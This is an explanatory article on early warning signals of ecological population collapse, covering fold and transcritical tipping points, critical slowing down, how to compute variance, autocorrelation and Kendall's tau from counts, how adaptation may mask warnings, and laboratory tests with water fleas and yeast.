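# Early warning signals of population collapse, and whether adaptation hides them

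## Tipping points, slow recovery and adaptation

An early warning signal is a statistic, computed from monitoring data, that ecologists expect to change before a population collapses. These signals are based on the idea that a population close to collapse recovers more slowly from small setbacks than a healthy one, and that this slow recovery shows up in population counts. Conservation biologists hope to use the signals to protect a failing fish stock before it collapses. A doctor or a farmer might use them to judge whether a treatment is about to wipe out an infection or a pest. Their reliability depends a good deal on whether the population evolves during the decline.

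### How a population passes the point of no return

Most populations stay near an equilibrium, a level at which births balance deaths. If numbers drop a little below it, each survivor has more food and space, so births exceed deaths and the population recovers. If numbers rise above it, crowding brings them back down. When a pressure such as food shortage or fishing slowly increases, the equilibrium normally falls. A tipping point is the level of pressure beyond which the population can no longer sustain itself and declines to extinction or to a much lower level. Mathematicians call such a threshold a bifurcation. *Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates* (van Nes and Scheffer, 2007) describes two that are common in ecological models, the transcritical bifurcation and the fold bifurcation.

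At a transcritical bifurcation, the sustainable population size shrinks smoothly to zero. Suppose a population grows by 10% a day when uncrowded, and its growth rate falls steadily to zero as the habitat fills. If some pressure removes 2% of the animals each day, the population settles at 80% of what the habitat could hold. At 5% it settles at half, at 9% at a tenth, and at 10% it declines to zero. In a laboratory experiment, Drake and Griffen cut the food of water fleas until the population's growth rate fell below zero. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, classify that collapse as transcritical and note that a manager would probably see this sort of extinction coming anyway, since the last step is from a very small population to none.

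A fold bifurcation gives managers less warning, because a population that is still sizeable loses its stable level and collapses suddenly. The usual cause is a strong Allee effect, in which growth per individual is fastest at intermediate densities and negative below a critical density. Animals that are too sparse may fail to find mates, hunt in groups or fend off predators. The physicist Lei Dai told MIT News that adult honeybees help the brood develop, so a colony can be too small to replace itself.

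Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, grew baker's yeast in sucrose. Yeast breaks this sugar down outside the cell, so each cell feeds partly on sugar that its neighbours have broken down. Cells at middling density grew about 40% faster than scattered ones. Every day the team moved a small fraction of each culture, for instance one part in 750, into fresh medium and discarded the rest, which acts like a death rate. Scattered cells could not make up the daily loss, so cultures that started below a critical density died out, while those that started above it settled at a stable density. As the team raised the dilution, the stable density fell and the critical density rose towards it. At a dilution of 250, populations could always persist. Between 500 and 1,600, their fate depended on how many cells they started with, and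 at higher dilutions every culture went extinct.

The fold is the point where the stable level and the critical density meet. Because they meet well above zero, a population can collapse without declining much beforehand. Dai and colleagues think the sardine stocks off California and Japan in the 1940s and the Canadian cod in the 1990s likely collapsed this way. Such a collapse is also harder to reverse than to prevent. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026), in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, note that managers typically have to reduce the pressure well below the original threshold before the old state returns.

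A fold does not require an Allee effect. Wissel (1981), in *Lassen sich ökologische Instabilitäten Vorhersagen* ("Can ecological instabilities be predicted"), considered rotifers (microscopic water animals) from which an experimenter removes a fixed number every day. The population produces its largest daily surplus at some intermediate size. Once the harvest exceeds that surplus, the rotifers cannot replace their losses at any population size, and they crash from a population that was still fairly large. If the experimenter removed a fixed share instead, the same population would shrink smoothly, like the invented population above. So the type of tipping point depends on how the pressure works as well as on the species.

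### Why recovery slows

The recovery rate, written λ, measures how fast a population returns to its usual level after a small shock. In the invented population, it is the 10% growth rate minus the share that the pressure removes. With 2% removal, a small gap between the population and its usual level closes by about 8% a day and halves in nine days. With 9% removal, the gap closes by 1% a day and takes about ten weeks to halve. The recovery rate falls towards zero as a tipping point nears, which is called critical slowing down.

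A population just below its usual level recovers because births exceed deaths, and recovery slows as rising pressure shrinks that excess. Near a fold, the population grows only at densities between the critical density and the usual level, and its growth there falls to zero as the two levels converge. Wissel compared the population to an object sliding into a valley. The object returns more slowly when the sides are less steep, and the valley flattens as the threshold approaches. Van Nes and Scheffer give a more general argument. The equilibrium attracts the population some way before the tipping point, but neither attracts nor repels it at the tipping point itself. If the pull changes continuously with the pressure, it must weaken gradually in between.

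In the invented population, λ falls in a straight line as the pressure rises. Wissel calculated that near a fold, λ is instead proportional to the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold, at least for a population that returns without oscillating. It therefore loses half its value over the last quarter of the distance. Wissel saw this as a way to forecast the threshold without reaching it. An experimenter could measure the return time at a few safe levels of pressure, plot the squared recovery rate against the pressure, and extend the line to zero.

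Researchers can rarely disturb a wild population repeatedly and time its recovery, but Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues point out in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* that weather, disease and chance disturb populations all the time. A population that recovers slowly has not recovered from one shock when the next arrives, so the effects accumulate, and the counts stray further from their usual level and stay away longer. Slower recovery should therefore raise the two most common warning signals: the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the counts divided by their mean, and the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each count and the next.

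Recovery should slow before a collapse, but the two do not always go together. A sudden shock can destroy a population that was nowhere near a tipping point, and Boettiger and colleagues collect models in which the variance falls before a collapse. Van Nes and Scheffer warn that recovery can also slow near thresholds that involve no catastrophe.

The idea that recovery slows near a tipping point came to ecology from physics. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes trace it to work on magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. In the 1960s and 1970s, ecologists showed that even simple models of nature could jump abruptly from one state to another, and in 1981 Wissel asked whether such jumps could be predicted. His motivating example was a power station that warms a river until a species disappears. Van Nes and Scheffer credit him with proving mathematically in 1984 that the recovery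 rate falls to zero near tipping points in all continuous differential equations.

Researchers later moved from measuring return times to looking for warning signals in ordinary monitoring data. According to UW-Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, ecologists noticed odd blips in computer simulations of the spruce budworm, a forest pest, just before each simulated outbreak, and the economist William Brock explained them with bifurcation theory. Carpenter and Brock (2006), in *Rising variance*, proposed growing variance as a leading indicator of ecological change. In 2009 Scheffer and colleagues reviewed work on early warning signals in fisheries, climate, financial markets and epileptic seizures, and much of the later research builds on that review. Seventeen years later, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes judge that the theory is promising but has not yet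 fully become a working forecasting tool.

### Recovery rate and resilience

Here resilience means the largest sudden loss a population can suffer and still recover. For a population with an Allee effect, that is the gap between its usual level and the critical density. Ecologists have also used the word to mean how quickly a population recovers. Here that speed is called the recovery rate, and it describes the response to small shocks.

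Dai and colleagues demonstrated a loss of resilience by exposing their yeast to salty medium for one day. Cultures at low dilution recovered, but those at higher dilution fell below the critical density and went extinct. The highest dilution in this test, 825, was only about half the level at which the yeast would have collapsed without the salt.

The common warning signals all track the recovery rate. They also reflect resilience, the size of shock a population can survive, only if the two decline together, which they need not do. Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015), in *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, compare a wide, shallow valley with a narrow, steep one. A population in the wide valley recovers slowly but can survive a heavy loss. In the narrow valley it recovers quickly from small disturbances, and its counts vary little, but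 a moderately large shock pushes it out. Recovery rate and resilience both reach zero at a fold, but one can decline faster than the other on the way. For the same loss of resilience, the yeast's recovery rate fell more under heavier dilution than under a shrinking sugar supply, so the signals were weaker in the starving cultures.

Where no critical density exists, as in the invented population, resilience is nearly the size of the whole population, because a few survivors can in principle rebuild it. This helps a rare orchid recover but also makes an infection harder to eliminate.

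### When the population itself changes

Adaptation is heritable change that raises survival or reproduction under the current pressure. It needs heritable variation, meaning differences between individuals that their offspring inherit. If some bacteria in an infection tolerate a drug slightly better than the rest, they leave more descendants, and the next generation tolerates it better on average. The useful variants may exist before the pressure begins or arise by mutation during the decline.

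Biologists speak of evolutionary rescue when adaptation turns a decline towards extinction back into growth. Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, in *Modeling evolutionary rescue*, trace the term to a 1995 paper by Gomulkiewicz and Holt and describe the process as a race. After an abrupt change, the original type declines while a rare variant with positive growth may establish itself. If it does, the total count falls and then recovers in a U shape. Large populations and mild or slow changes favour rescue. If the pressure rises gradually, there may be no U, because the population adapts quickly enough to keep its numbers steady as long as the change stays below a critical speed.

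Adaptation is a problem for the warning signals because their theory assumes that the population's growth rate, sensitivity to the pressure and critical density stay fixed while the pressure changes. Under that assumption, a given pressure corresponds to one recovery rate and the tipping point does not move. Suppose the invented population, under 9% daily removal, evolves a way to avoid half of the removals. At the same pressure, its recovery rate rises from 1% to 5.5% a day, and its tipping point moves from 10% to 20% removal. The calmer counts correctly reflect the population's current state, but a forecaster who still expects collapse at 10% will be badly wrong. Wissel's extrapolation has the same problem, since each point on the plotted line may belong to a population with slightly different properties.

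Experimental evidence indicates that tipping points move. Biologists at Monash University kept a community of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli* evolving for 4,000 generations. The university's *New study reveals evolution's role in ecosystem stability and tipping points* reports that stronger competition between the evolved microbes brought collapse earlier, while evolution under environmental stress delayed it. In the three models of *Fast environmental change and eco-evolutionary feedbacks can drive regime shifts in ecosystems*, heritable variation moved the tipping point to a higher stress level, but when stress rose fast enough, the system collapsed before reaching that point. Baruah, Clements and Ozgul (2019), in *Eco-evolutionary processes underlying early warning signals of population declines*, found that evolutionary and ecological factors also significantly affect the strength of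 warning signals computed from counts. The most worrying possibility is masking, in which adaptation keeps a warning signal from appearing even though collapse is close.

Early warning signals work best when pressure rises slowly and observers can collect a long series of counts. A slow rise also gives the population time to adapt, so it is hard to avoid the problem by using the signals only where evolution is too slow to matter.

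Whether a missed warning or a false one does more harm depends on the observer's goal. Uecker and colleagues note that rescue seems too unlikely in conservation and is too likely in medicine and agriculture. A conservationist welcomes adaptation, hopes to see no warning signals, and loses most when a signal fails to appear and nobody acts. Someone trying to eliminate a pest or pathogen hopes to see recovery slow down, because that suggests the pressure is nearly sufficient. If the target has an Allee effect, they need only push it below its critical density. For them, a missing signal mostly means wasted effort or giving up too early. A false signal is worse, because they may ease off while a resistant variant is already growing. Stronger pressure may not prevent this, because although it leaves less time for a resistant variant to arise, it also removes the competitors of any variant that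 does. Uecker and colleagues consider it unclear in general which effect is larger.

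## Computing the signals from a series of counts

The invented population that grows by 10% a day when uncrowded follows a standard equation, the logistic model with removal:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − hN

Here N is the population size, r is its growth rate when uncrowded, K is the number the habitat could hold, and h is the share of the population that the pressure removes each day. The equation is simple enough that we can work out by hand what each warning signal should do and how much data an observer needs to see it. One example is a faster-growing species with r = 0.6 a day and K = 1,000, counted once a day.

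### What the model predicts

Setting growth equal to removal gives a stable level of K(1 − h/r), which is 833 animals at h = 0.1 and 167 at h = 0.5. At h = 0.6 the population reaches its tipping point, a transcritical bifurcation. For a small gap y between the population and its stable level, terms in y² are negligible and the equation reduces to dy/dt = −(r − h)y. The recovery rate is therefore again the growth rate minus the removed share, λ = r − h, and a gap shrinks to exp(−λ) of its size from one daily count to the next.

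Meanwhile shocks keep opening new gaps. Suppose each day brings a random gain or loss e, of the same typical size whatever the state of the population. Each gap is then what remains of yesterday's gap plus a new shock:

y(tomorrow) = exp(−λ) × y(today) + e

The multiplier exp(−λ) is the lag-1 autocorrelation. The variance V stops changing when daily shrinkage offsets daily shocks, so V = exp(−2λ)V + s², where s² is the variance of a single shock. Solving for V gives V = s²/(1 − exp(−2λ)). *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) reports the autocorrelation for any interval Δ between counts as exp(−λΔ), so an observer can estimate the recovery rate λ as −ln(autocorrelation)/Δ.

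| Daily removal h | Stable level | Recovery rate λ | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance, relative to h = 0.1 | Coefficient of variation, relative to h = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 833 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 667 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 333 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 167 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 3.5 | 9.3 |

Most of the rise in variance comes late. At h = 0.3, halfway to the tipping point, the variance has grown by only 40%. The coefficient of variation rises much more, but mostly because the mean shrinks, which is visible in the counts themselves.

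The last two columns assume that shocks stay the same size. Proverbio, Skupin and Gonçalves (2023), in *Systematic analysis and optimization of early warning signals for critical transitions*, show that the autocorrelation is the same whether shocks are constant or scale with the population, but the variance and the coefficient of variation differ. If shocks are proportional to population size, as when a hard winter kills a tenth of a population whether it is large or small, the variance in the logistic example falls to about a seventh of its starting value as h goes from 0.1 to 0.5, even though recovery is five times slower. The coefficient of variation still nearly doubles. If instead the variance of the shocks is proportional to population size, as when chance births and deaths happen at fixed rates per head, the smaller shocks roughly cancel the slower recovery and the variance changes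 little. An observer who sees autocorrelation rise while variance falls should therefore consider what kind of shocks the population faces before dismissing the warning.

If shocks arrive continuously instead of once per count, the variance is proportional to 1/λ, and it grows fivefold in the example instead of 3.5 times. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) contains the derivation for continuous shocks.

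Du Plessis and colleagues list the assumptions behind this kind of calculation. The pressure has to change slowly and in a consistent direction, and move the population towards a bifurcation. The shocks should be small and have no pattern of their own, and the counts should be frequent and accurate enough to estimate λ. They add that it is often unclear how to check whether a given system meets these conditions.

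### Collecting evenly spaced counts

Autocorrelation depends on the interval between counts as well as on the recovery rate. At λ = 0.5, daily counts have an autocorrelation of 0.61 and counts on alternate days 0.37. If a monitoring programme switches from alternate days to daily counts halfway through, autocorrelation will rise even if the recovery rate has not changed.

Missing counts create a similar problem. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, warn that filling a gap with the average of its neighbours introduces artificial autocorrelation. The filled-in value always lies between its neighbours. If observers miss more counts late in the series, when funding is short or the population is small, filling the gaps can produce a convincing false warning. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting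 Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, advise checking that filled-in points are spread evenly along the whole series. Another option is to drop counts until the spacing is even, but this leaves less data.

Counting errors add variance and lower the measured autocorrelation. If the errors have the same variance as the true fluctuations at h = 0.1, the measured autocorrelation is about 0.30 instead of 0.61. If the observers later adopt a near-perfect method, it doubles. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes warn that a change of instrument can bias both variance and autocorrelation. The observers should record the dates of any changes in method, to check whether a signal jumps on those dates.

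### Removing the trend

The fall in the stable level itself adds variation to the counts. If the level drops steadily by 100 animals within a window, the drop alone gives the counts a standard deviation of 29. It also makes neighbouring counts similar, because early counts are high and late ones low. Analysts therefore estimate the trend and compute the signals from the residuals, which are the differences between the counts and the trend.

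The usual tool is a Gaussian smoother, which replaces each count with a weighted average of the counts around it. Its bandwidth sets how far the average reaches. Dakos and colleagues used a bandwidth of 10% of the length of the series. When they tried narrow bandwidths on a simulated population approaching a fold, some of the upward trends in standard deviation turned downward, probably because the smoother followed the counts so closely that it removed the fluctuations along with the trend. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes say instead that narrow bandwidths leave the trend in place. Dakos and colleagues seem to be right, since a curve that passes through every count leaves no residuals. A bandwidth that is too wide leaves some of the decline in the residuals, which then stay above or below zero for long stretches.

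Subtracting each count from the next also removes a steady trend, but Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes advise against it because it distorts the autocorrelation. In the logistic example, as h rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the autocorrelation of the day-to-day differences rises only from −0.20 to −0.05, and their variance falls by 16%, while the variance of the counts themselves grows 3.5 times.

Seasons need the same treatment as trends, because an annual cycle makes counts a few weeks apart resemble each other regardless of how quickly the population recovers.

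### Choosing a window and computing the signals

A window is a run of consecutive counts from which the analyst computes one value of each signal. It then slides forward, often by one count at a time, to give the next value. Within each window the calculations are short:

- The variance is the average squared residual, and the standard deviation is its square root.
- The coefficient of variation needs the mean of the original counts or of the fitted trend, because residuals average about zero.
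- The lag-1 autocorrelation is the sum of each residual times the next one, divided by the sum of the squared residuals.

Short windows give erratic values, and long ones mix counts from when the population was healthy with counts from when it was in trouble. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report a guideline of at least 30 to 50 counts for either variance or autocorrelation, and say that using half the series is common. A window that starts at the first count and keeps growing gives steadier values, but the old data dilute a late change, and comparisons generally favour sliding windows for detecting an imminent collapse.

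When a population recovers slowly, each count resembles the previous one and adds little information, so the estimates get worse as collapse approaches, when they matter most. At h = 0.1, thirty daily counts estimate the variance about as well as fourteen independent counts would. At h = 0.5, they do only about as well as three.

*Early warning signals do not predict a warming-induced experimental epidemic* used a window that did not suit its data. The researchers sampled every three days, so a thirty-day window held only ten observations. Many of the statistics fell over time where theory predicted a rise, and the researchers suspected that these results were unreliable. Dakos and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over a grid of windows, from a quarter to three quarters of the series, and a range of bandwidths. If a trend appears only in one corner of the grid, the analyst's choices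 probably produced it.

*Early warning signs of critical transitions (2023)* points out that for some heavy-tailed distributions, which produce rare but very large shocks, the sample variance need not converge however many counts are used. It can therefore rise simply because a window includes a large shock, and no choice of window fixes this.

### Testing for a trend

Each window gives one value, so the autocorrelations might be 0.61, 0.58, 0.66, 0.71 and 0.69. Kendall's tau measures how consistently such a list rises. It is the number of pairs of values that rise over time minus the number that fall, divided by the total number of pairs. In this list, eight of the ten pairs rise and two fall, so tau is 0.6. A list that always rises scores 1, and one that always falls scores −1. Tau depends only on the order of the values, so a single extreme value has little effect.

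A high tau can arise by chance in a stable population, so it is not a warning in itself, though analysts often treat it as one. If thirty values were independent and had no trend, tau would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.13, and a tau of 0.6 would be very strong evidence of a trend. But values from sliding windows are far from independent. When a 30-count window moves forward by one, 29 of its counts stay the same, so a chance run of high values persists and looks like a trend. Boettiger and Hastings simulated a stable population whose autocorrelation rose with a tau of 0.7.

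Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2022), in *Practical guide to using Kendall's τ*, measured the effect of window size by simulating 400 series from a population under constant pressure. A tau at the 90th percentile with windows of 5% of the series was only at the 60th percentile with windows of 50%, the size most analysts use. They recommend a modified Mann–Kendall test, which widens the expected spread of tau based on how strongly neighbouring values in the list resemble each other. In their simulations the adjusted spread matched the true spread well, and the test needs only one series. Moving the window in larger steps also helps, but it delays the warning and leaves fewer values to test.

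The test should also allow for a fall in the signals. Under some kinds of pressure, a population with an Allee effect recovers faster as collapse approaches, so its signals decline. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes advise testing for a trend in either direction unless a model of the population predicts which one to expect.

### Comparing with a control or a simulated series

The best comparison is a similar population that does not face the rising pressure, counted by the same people in the same way. Bad weather and changes in method affect both populations, so a rise in the signals that appears only in the threatened one is much more persuasive. Laboratories can usually arrange this comparison, but field biologists rarely can, so they rely on simulated series instead.

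Dakos and colleagues fitted an autoregressive moving-average model to their residuals. This model predicts each value from recent values and recent shocks using fixed coefficients, so it describes a population whose recovery rate is constant. They generated 1,000 artificial series from the model, computed the signals in the same windows, and counted how often tau was at least as high as in the original data. This happened in at most one in a thousand series for autocorrelation, but in about 7% for standard deviation and 80% for skewness, even though the original data came from a simulated population that was about to collapse.

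Shuffling the counts is easier but much worse, because it destroys the similarity between neighbouring counts that any population normally shows. Boettiger and Hastings list it among the faulty comparisons. Chen and colleagues warn that if only 0.1% of simulated series match the data, the data probably did not come from a steady process of the kind simulated, but this does not mean that collapse is 99.9% likely.

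### How many counts are enough

*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) gives the sampling error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n counts as roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n). In the logistic example with 30 counts per window, the standard error is 0.15 at h = 0.1 and 0.08 at h = 0.5, and the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 0.16. The true rise in autocorrelation is 0.30, only 1.8 standard errors, even though the population has fallen by four fifths.

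With 37 counts the rise reaches two standard errors, but a test would still miss it about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each window needs about 72 counts. Earlier warnings need far more. Detecting the change from h = 0.1 to h = 0.4 takes about 170 counts per window, the change to h = 0.3 about 470, and the change to h = 0.2 about 2,300. These figures are approximate and probably too low, since they assume perfect counting and a steady pressure within each window.

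Counting twice a day instead of once shortens the window only from 72 days to 65, and even continuous monitoring would need about 59. The limit is how many times the population drifts away and comes back, and each cycle takes weeks at λ = 0.1. If the pressure climbs from 0.1 to 0.5 within a hundred days, no schedule of counts on a single population will give a reliable autocorrelation at both ends of that rise.

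An experimenter with many similar cultures growing in parallel can avoid this problem by correlating today's counts with tomorrow's across the whole set, which requires no long window and no trend removal. In the logistic example, about 40 cultures at each level of pressure would be enough. Boettiger and Hastings point out that the theory describes such sets of replicates, and that averaging over time is a substitute for them.

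The variance is often noisier than the autocorrelation. With 30 counts at h = 0.5, its standard error is about 80% of the variance itself. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found the opposite in a model of Atlantic currents, where a 50-year window was enough to detect the rise in variance, while detecting the rise in autocorrelation at the same point took about 75 years. They used a different sampling interval, and their formulas rely on approximations for closely spaced observations, so their ranking probably does not carry over to every population.

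Boettiger and Hastings tested the statistical power of warning signals on three series. They fitted each series with a stable model and a model drifting towards a fold bifurcation, then simulated 500 new series from each model. They set the alarm threshold so that stable populations would trigger it 5% of the time.

| Series | Counts | Collapses detected from the trend in variance | Collapses detected by comparing fitted models |
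|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated overharvested population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a failing laboratory population | 16 | 5% | 34% |
| Ice-core record before a glaciation | 121 | 5% | 100% |

A 5% detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate is no better than guessing. The last column comes from measuring how much better the drifting model fits the data than the stable one. This method uses all the counts at once and needs no windows. The comparison favours it somewhat, because the simulated collapses came from the same model that it fits. Even so, the ice-core row shows that extra data do not help much if the analyst reduces them to the tau of a sliding variance.

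Chen and colleagues simulated a population under increasing harvest, stopping at a harvest rate of 1.1, well below the collapse threshold of 2.6. Tau tended to be positive with 2,000 observations or more, but with 200 or fewer it was as likely to be negative as positive, so it gave effectively no signal. This agrees with the logistic calculation, in which an early warning requires hundreds or thousands of counts.

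### Timing the return from a small shock

An observer who can disturb the population can measure λ directly, rather than infer it from fluctuations, by removing some individuals and counting the population as it recovers. If the gap between the count and equilibrium halves in t days, λ is ln(2)/t. In the logistic example, this halving time lengthens from 1.4 days at h = 0.1 to 6.9 days at h = 0.5. Wissel's extrapolation to the threshold is simpler in this example than near a fold, because λ does not have to be squared. Extrapolating from λ = 0.5 at h = 0.1 and λ = 0.3 at h = 0.3 correctly gives a tipping point of h = 0.6.

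The size of the shock is hard to choose. Suppose ordinary daily shocks have a standard deviation of 10 animals. At h = 0.5 the population then varies around its level of 167 with a standard deviation of about 23, so its recovery from a loss of 17 would not be visible. Recovery from a loss of 80 would be visible, but in the logistic model a population at half its stable level initially closes the gap at only half the rate λ, so the experimenter would think collapse was nearer than it is. Repeating moderate shocks in several replicates and averaging the recoveries is safer than using one large shock.

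Global Tipping Points (2023) lists two requirements for measuring recovery directly that field data often fail to meet: a well-defined disturbance, and clear knowledge of when the population has returned to its stable level. In a declining population that level is moving, so an undisturbed control is useful here too. The direct method is more reliable than variance when the environment is becoming more erratic, because stronger random shocks raise the variance of a population that is in no danger but do not change how fast it recovers.

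### Skewness and neighbouring populations

Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution of counts is. It is the average cubed residual divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Near a fold, a population that dips towards its critical density returns slowly, so the counts may develop a long tail of low values, which makes skewness more negative. An analyst who looks only for a rise in skewness will miss this change.

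Skewness is the weakest of the common signals. Even with 30 independent counts, its standard error is about 0.45, and correlation between counts makes it larger. Global Tipping Points notes that a change in skewness is not a result of critical slowing down. Proverbio and colleagues think that differences in the type of shock explain why one study proposed skewness as a signal while the yeast experiments found no clear trend in it.

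Where a species lives in several connected patches, an observer can compare counts across patches instead of over time. When recovery is slow, a local shortage lasts long enough for migration to spread it to neighbouring patches, so neighbours become more alike. To compute the spatial correlation, the observer multiplies each patch's deviation from the average by that of each neighbour, averages these products, and divides by the variance across patches. If individuals move at random, the distance over which patches resemble each other is proportional to 1/√λ. In the logistic example, this distance would be about 2.2 times as long at h = 0.5 as at h = 0.1.

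*Early Warning Signals of Ecological Transitions* covers a range of spatial methods for ecosystems. They suit places without long records because one good survey gives a value. The survey must cover many patches, and the patches must differ for reasons other than habitat quality. A drought that moves across a region will make neighbouring patches alike whatever their recovery rate. Spatial signals also need more care with the direction of change. *Applicability of spatial early warning signals to complex network dynamics* reports that some of these signals fell before tipping in network simulations, and the researchers concluded that tau alone was not a useful way to compare them.

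### Using variance alone

Variance can rise even when no tipping point lies ahead, so *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) uses the shape of the rise to detect one. Near a transcritical bifurcation, the variance should grow in proportion to one over the remaining distance to the threshold, and near a fold, in proportion to one over the square root of that distance. Both curves steepen as the threshold gets closer, whereas the variance of a population that merely faces stronger shocks might rise in a straight line.

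The method, called TIPMOC, estimates the variance from 100 samples at each level of pressure. After eight levels, it fits a straight line to the variances so far, and also a curve that rises to infinity at some future pressure. It repeats both fits at each new level and compares them, with a penalty for the curve's extra parameters. If the curve fits much better three times in a row, even with the penalty, TIPMOC raises an alarm and forecasts the threshold as the pressure at which the curve becomes infinite.

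One of Masuda's test models is the logistic model with removal, with r = 1. In 100 simulations, the method detected the approaching tipping point 96 times. The forecast threshold averaged 0.997 against a true value of 1, but only 59% of forecasts fell between 0.9 and 1.1. When the alarm came earlier, the forecast threshold tended to be too close. In 100 runs of a process with no tipping point, whose variance grew linearly, the method raised no false alarms, although tau averaged 0.87.

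This deals with a serious weakness of tau, but it needs many samples. The earliest possible alarm comes after ten levels of pressure, or 1,000 samples, and Masuda allowed up to 50 levels. Overlapping windows could reduce the number of samples needed, but would make the method somewhat less sensitive. When successive shocks resembled each other, the method still detected 99% of collapses in one test system, but its forecasts of the threshold became almost useless. The harvesting simulations used shocks of constant size. If shocks shrink in proportion to the population, the variance of the logistic population falls in a straight line towards zero, so there is no upward curve to detect. Masuda did not apply the method to real data, because experiments have so far given little evidence that variance grows without limit near a tipping point.

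## How the signals performed in laboratory populations

In a laboratory, an experimenter can grow dozens of nearly identical populations side by side and keep some under constant conditions, which avoids most of the problems of working from a single series of counts. If the signals failed in the laboratory, there would be little point in looking for them in a fishery. They did appear in most of the experiments described here, but the researchers usually needed many copies of the same population to see them.

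### Water fleas on shrinking rations

For *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010), Drake and Griffen raised 60 populations of water fleas. From day 154 they cut the food of 30 populations by 25% about once a month and fed the other 30 at a constant rate. They estimated that the underfed populations reached their tipping point around day 271, after about four cuts.

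Four statistics computed from the counts all gave evidence of the coming collapse as early as 110 days beforehand, about eight flea generations. Two composite indices, each combining the statistics into one number, did better.

To combine statistics measured on different scales into one index, an analyst must first express each as a distance from its normal value. Drake and Griffen took the normal values from the well-fed populations. When they built an index from the underfed populations alone, it never clearly passed its alarm level. Those populations had been going through temporary swings before the food cuts began, so their earlier data were a poor guide to normal fluctuations.

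The 110 days are somewhat suspect because they put the first evidence at about day 161, only a week after the first cut, when the populations were still far from the threshold. In the logistic example, the signals barely change that early. Part of the early signal may therefore come from the cut itself, since the populations had to adjust to a lower level and some probably did so faster than others. The well-fed controls cannot rule this out because their food was never cut. A third group that received one cut and then stayed on the reduced ration would have separated the effect of the cut from the effect of approaching the threshold.

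The result also depends on having 30 declining populations. Boettiger and Hastings tested a series of 16 counts from one declining flea population and found that the trend in its variance detected collapse no better than guessing. Dai and colleagues objected instead that the fleas' collapse was not sudden and that nobody had located the tipping point directly by experiment.

### Yeast at fixed levels of pressure

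Dai and colleagues designed their 2012 yeast experiment to fill that gap. They first had to find the fold, the dilution at which the stable and critical densities meet. At each of eight dilutions, they started cultures at many different densities and divided each day's density by the previous day's. This ratio equals one at both the stable and critical densities, so plotting it against density locates both. The two densities met at a dilution of about 1,600.

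They then let cultures settle at each dilution and tracked the fluctuations for five days, with at least 46 replicates per dilution. Each day they subtracted the replicates' average density from each culture's density to get its deviation. They calculated the standard deviation from the spread of these deviations, and the autocorrelation by comparing each culture's deviation on one day with its deviation on the next.

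The fluctuations began to grow substantially at a dilution factor of around 1,000, well before the fold bifurcation. The coefficient of variation eventually rose more than fourfold. The standard deviation more than doubled, so a good part of the rise in the coefficient came from a falling average.

Dai and colleagues reported autocorrelation as a time, which in theory equals 1/λ. This time rose from under two days to more than a week, with most of the rise above a dilution of 1,200. The equivalent rise in lag-1 autocorrelation is from below 0.61 to above 0.87. They also estimated the return time by fitting a curve to cultures approaching their stable level, and it lengthened too.

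Skewness gave no warning in the yeast experiment, and simulations by Dai and colleagues showed that a change would have been undetectable with their sample size. Earlier theory had predicted that skewness would grow towards the fold, but in the simulations it shrank because both sides of the valley flattened. Dai and colleagues cited the water flea experiment as one of two that gave some support to skewness, so the signal may depend on the species or the kind of shock.

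The salt shock test of resilience is more worrying alongside these results. The salt wiped out cultures at dilutions of 825 and below, but the coefficient of variation began its marked rise only at about 1,000. A manager who waited for that rise would have had cultures that a single shock could already kill.

Each culture stayed at one dilution throughout, so this experiment can't measure how many days before a collapse the signals appear. It shows how the signals behave when the pressure on a population changes infinitely slowly.

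### Yeast driven to collapse

In 2015, Dai and colleagues raised the pressure on cultures while they grew. They kept one set at a dilution of 500 for four days and then raised the dilution by 10% a day, passing 2,500 on day 21. They kept another set at a dilution of 500 and cut the sucrose by 20% a day, from 5% to 0.05%. Control cultures grew under constant conditions.

The team dated the tipping point to the first day when the average density was less than half of the previous day's. This was day 16 under rising dilution and day 20 under falling sucrose. Conditions on those days were close to the thresholds the team had mapped separately, a dilution of about 1,600 and a sucrose level of about 0.12%.

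As dilution rose, the coefficient of variation and the autocorrelation time both increased substantially at least three days before the tipping point. The dilution was 1,179 three days before that point, so the timing fits the experiment at fixed dilutions. The controls showed no trend. Both signals also rose as sucrose fell, but less.

Kendall's tau for the coefficient of variation was 0.71 under rising dilution and 0.59 under falling sucrose, and both trends were highly significant. For the autocorrelation time, it was only 0.27 and 0.09, and neither trend was significant.

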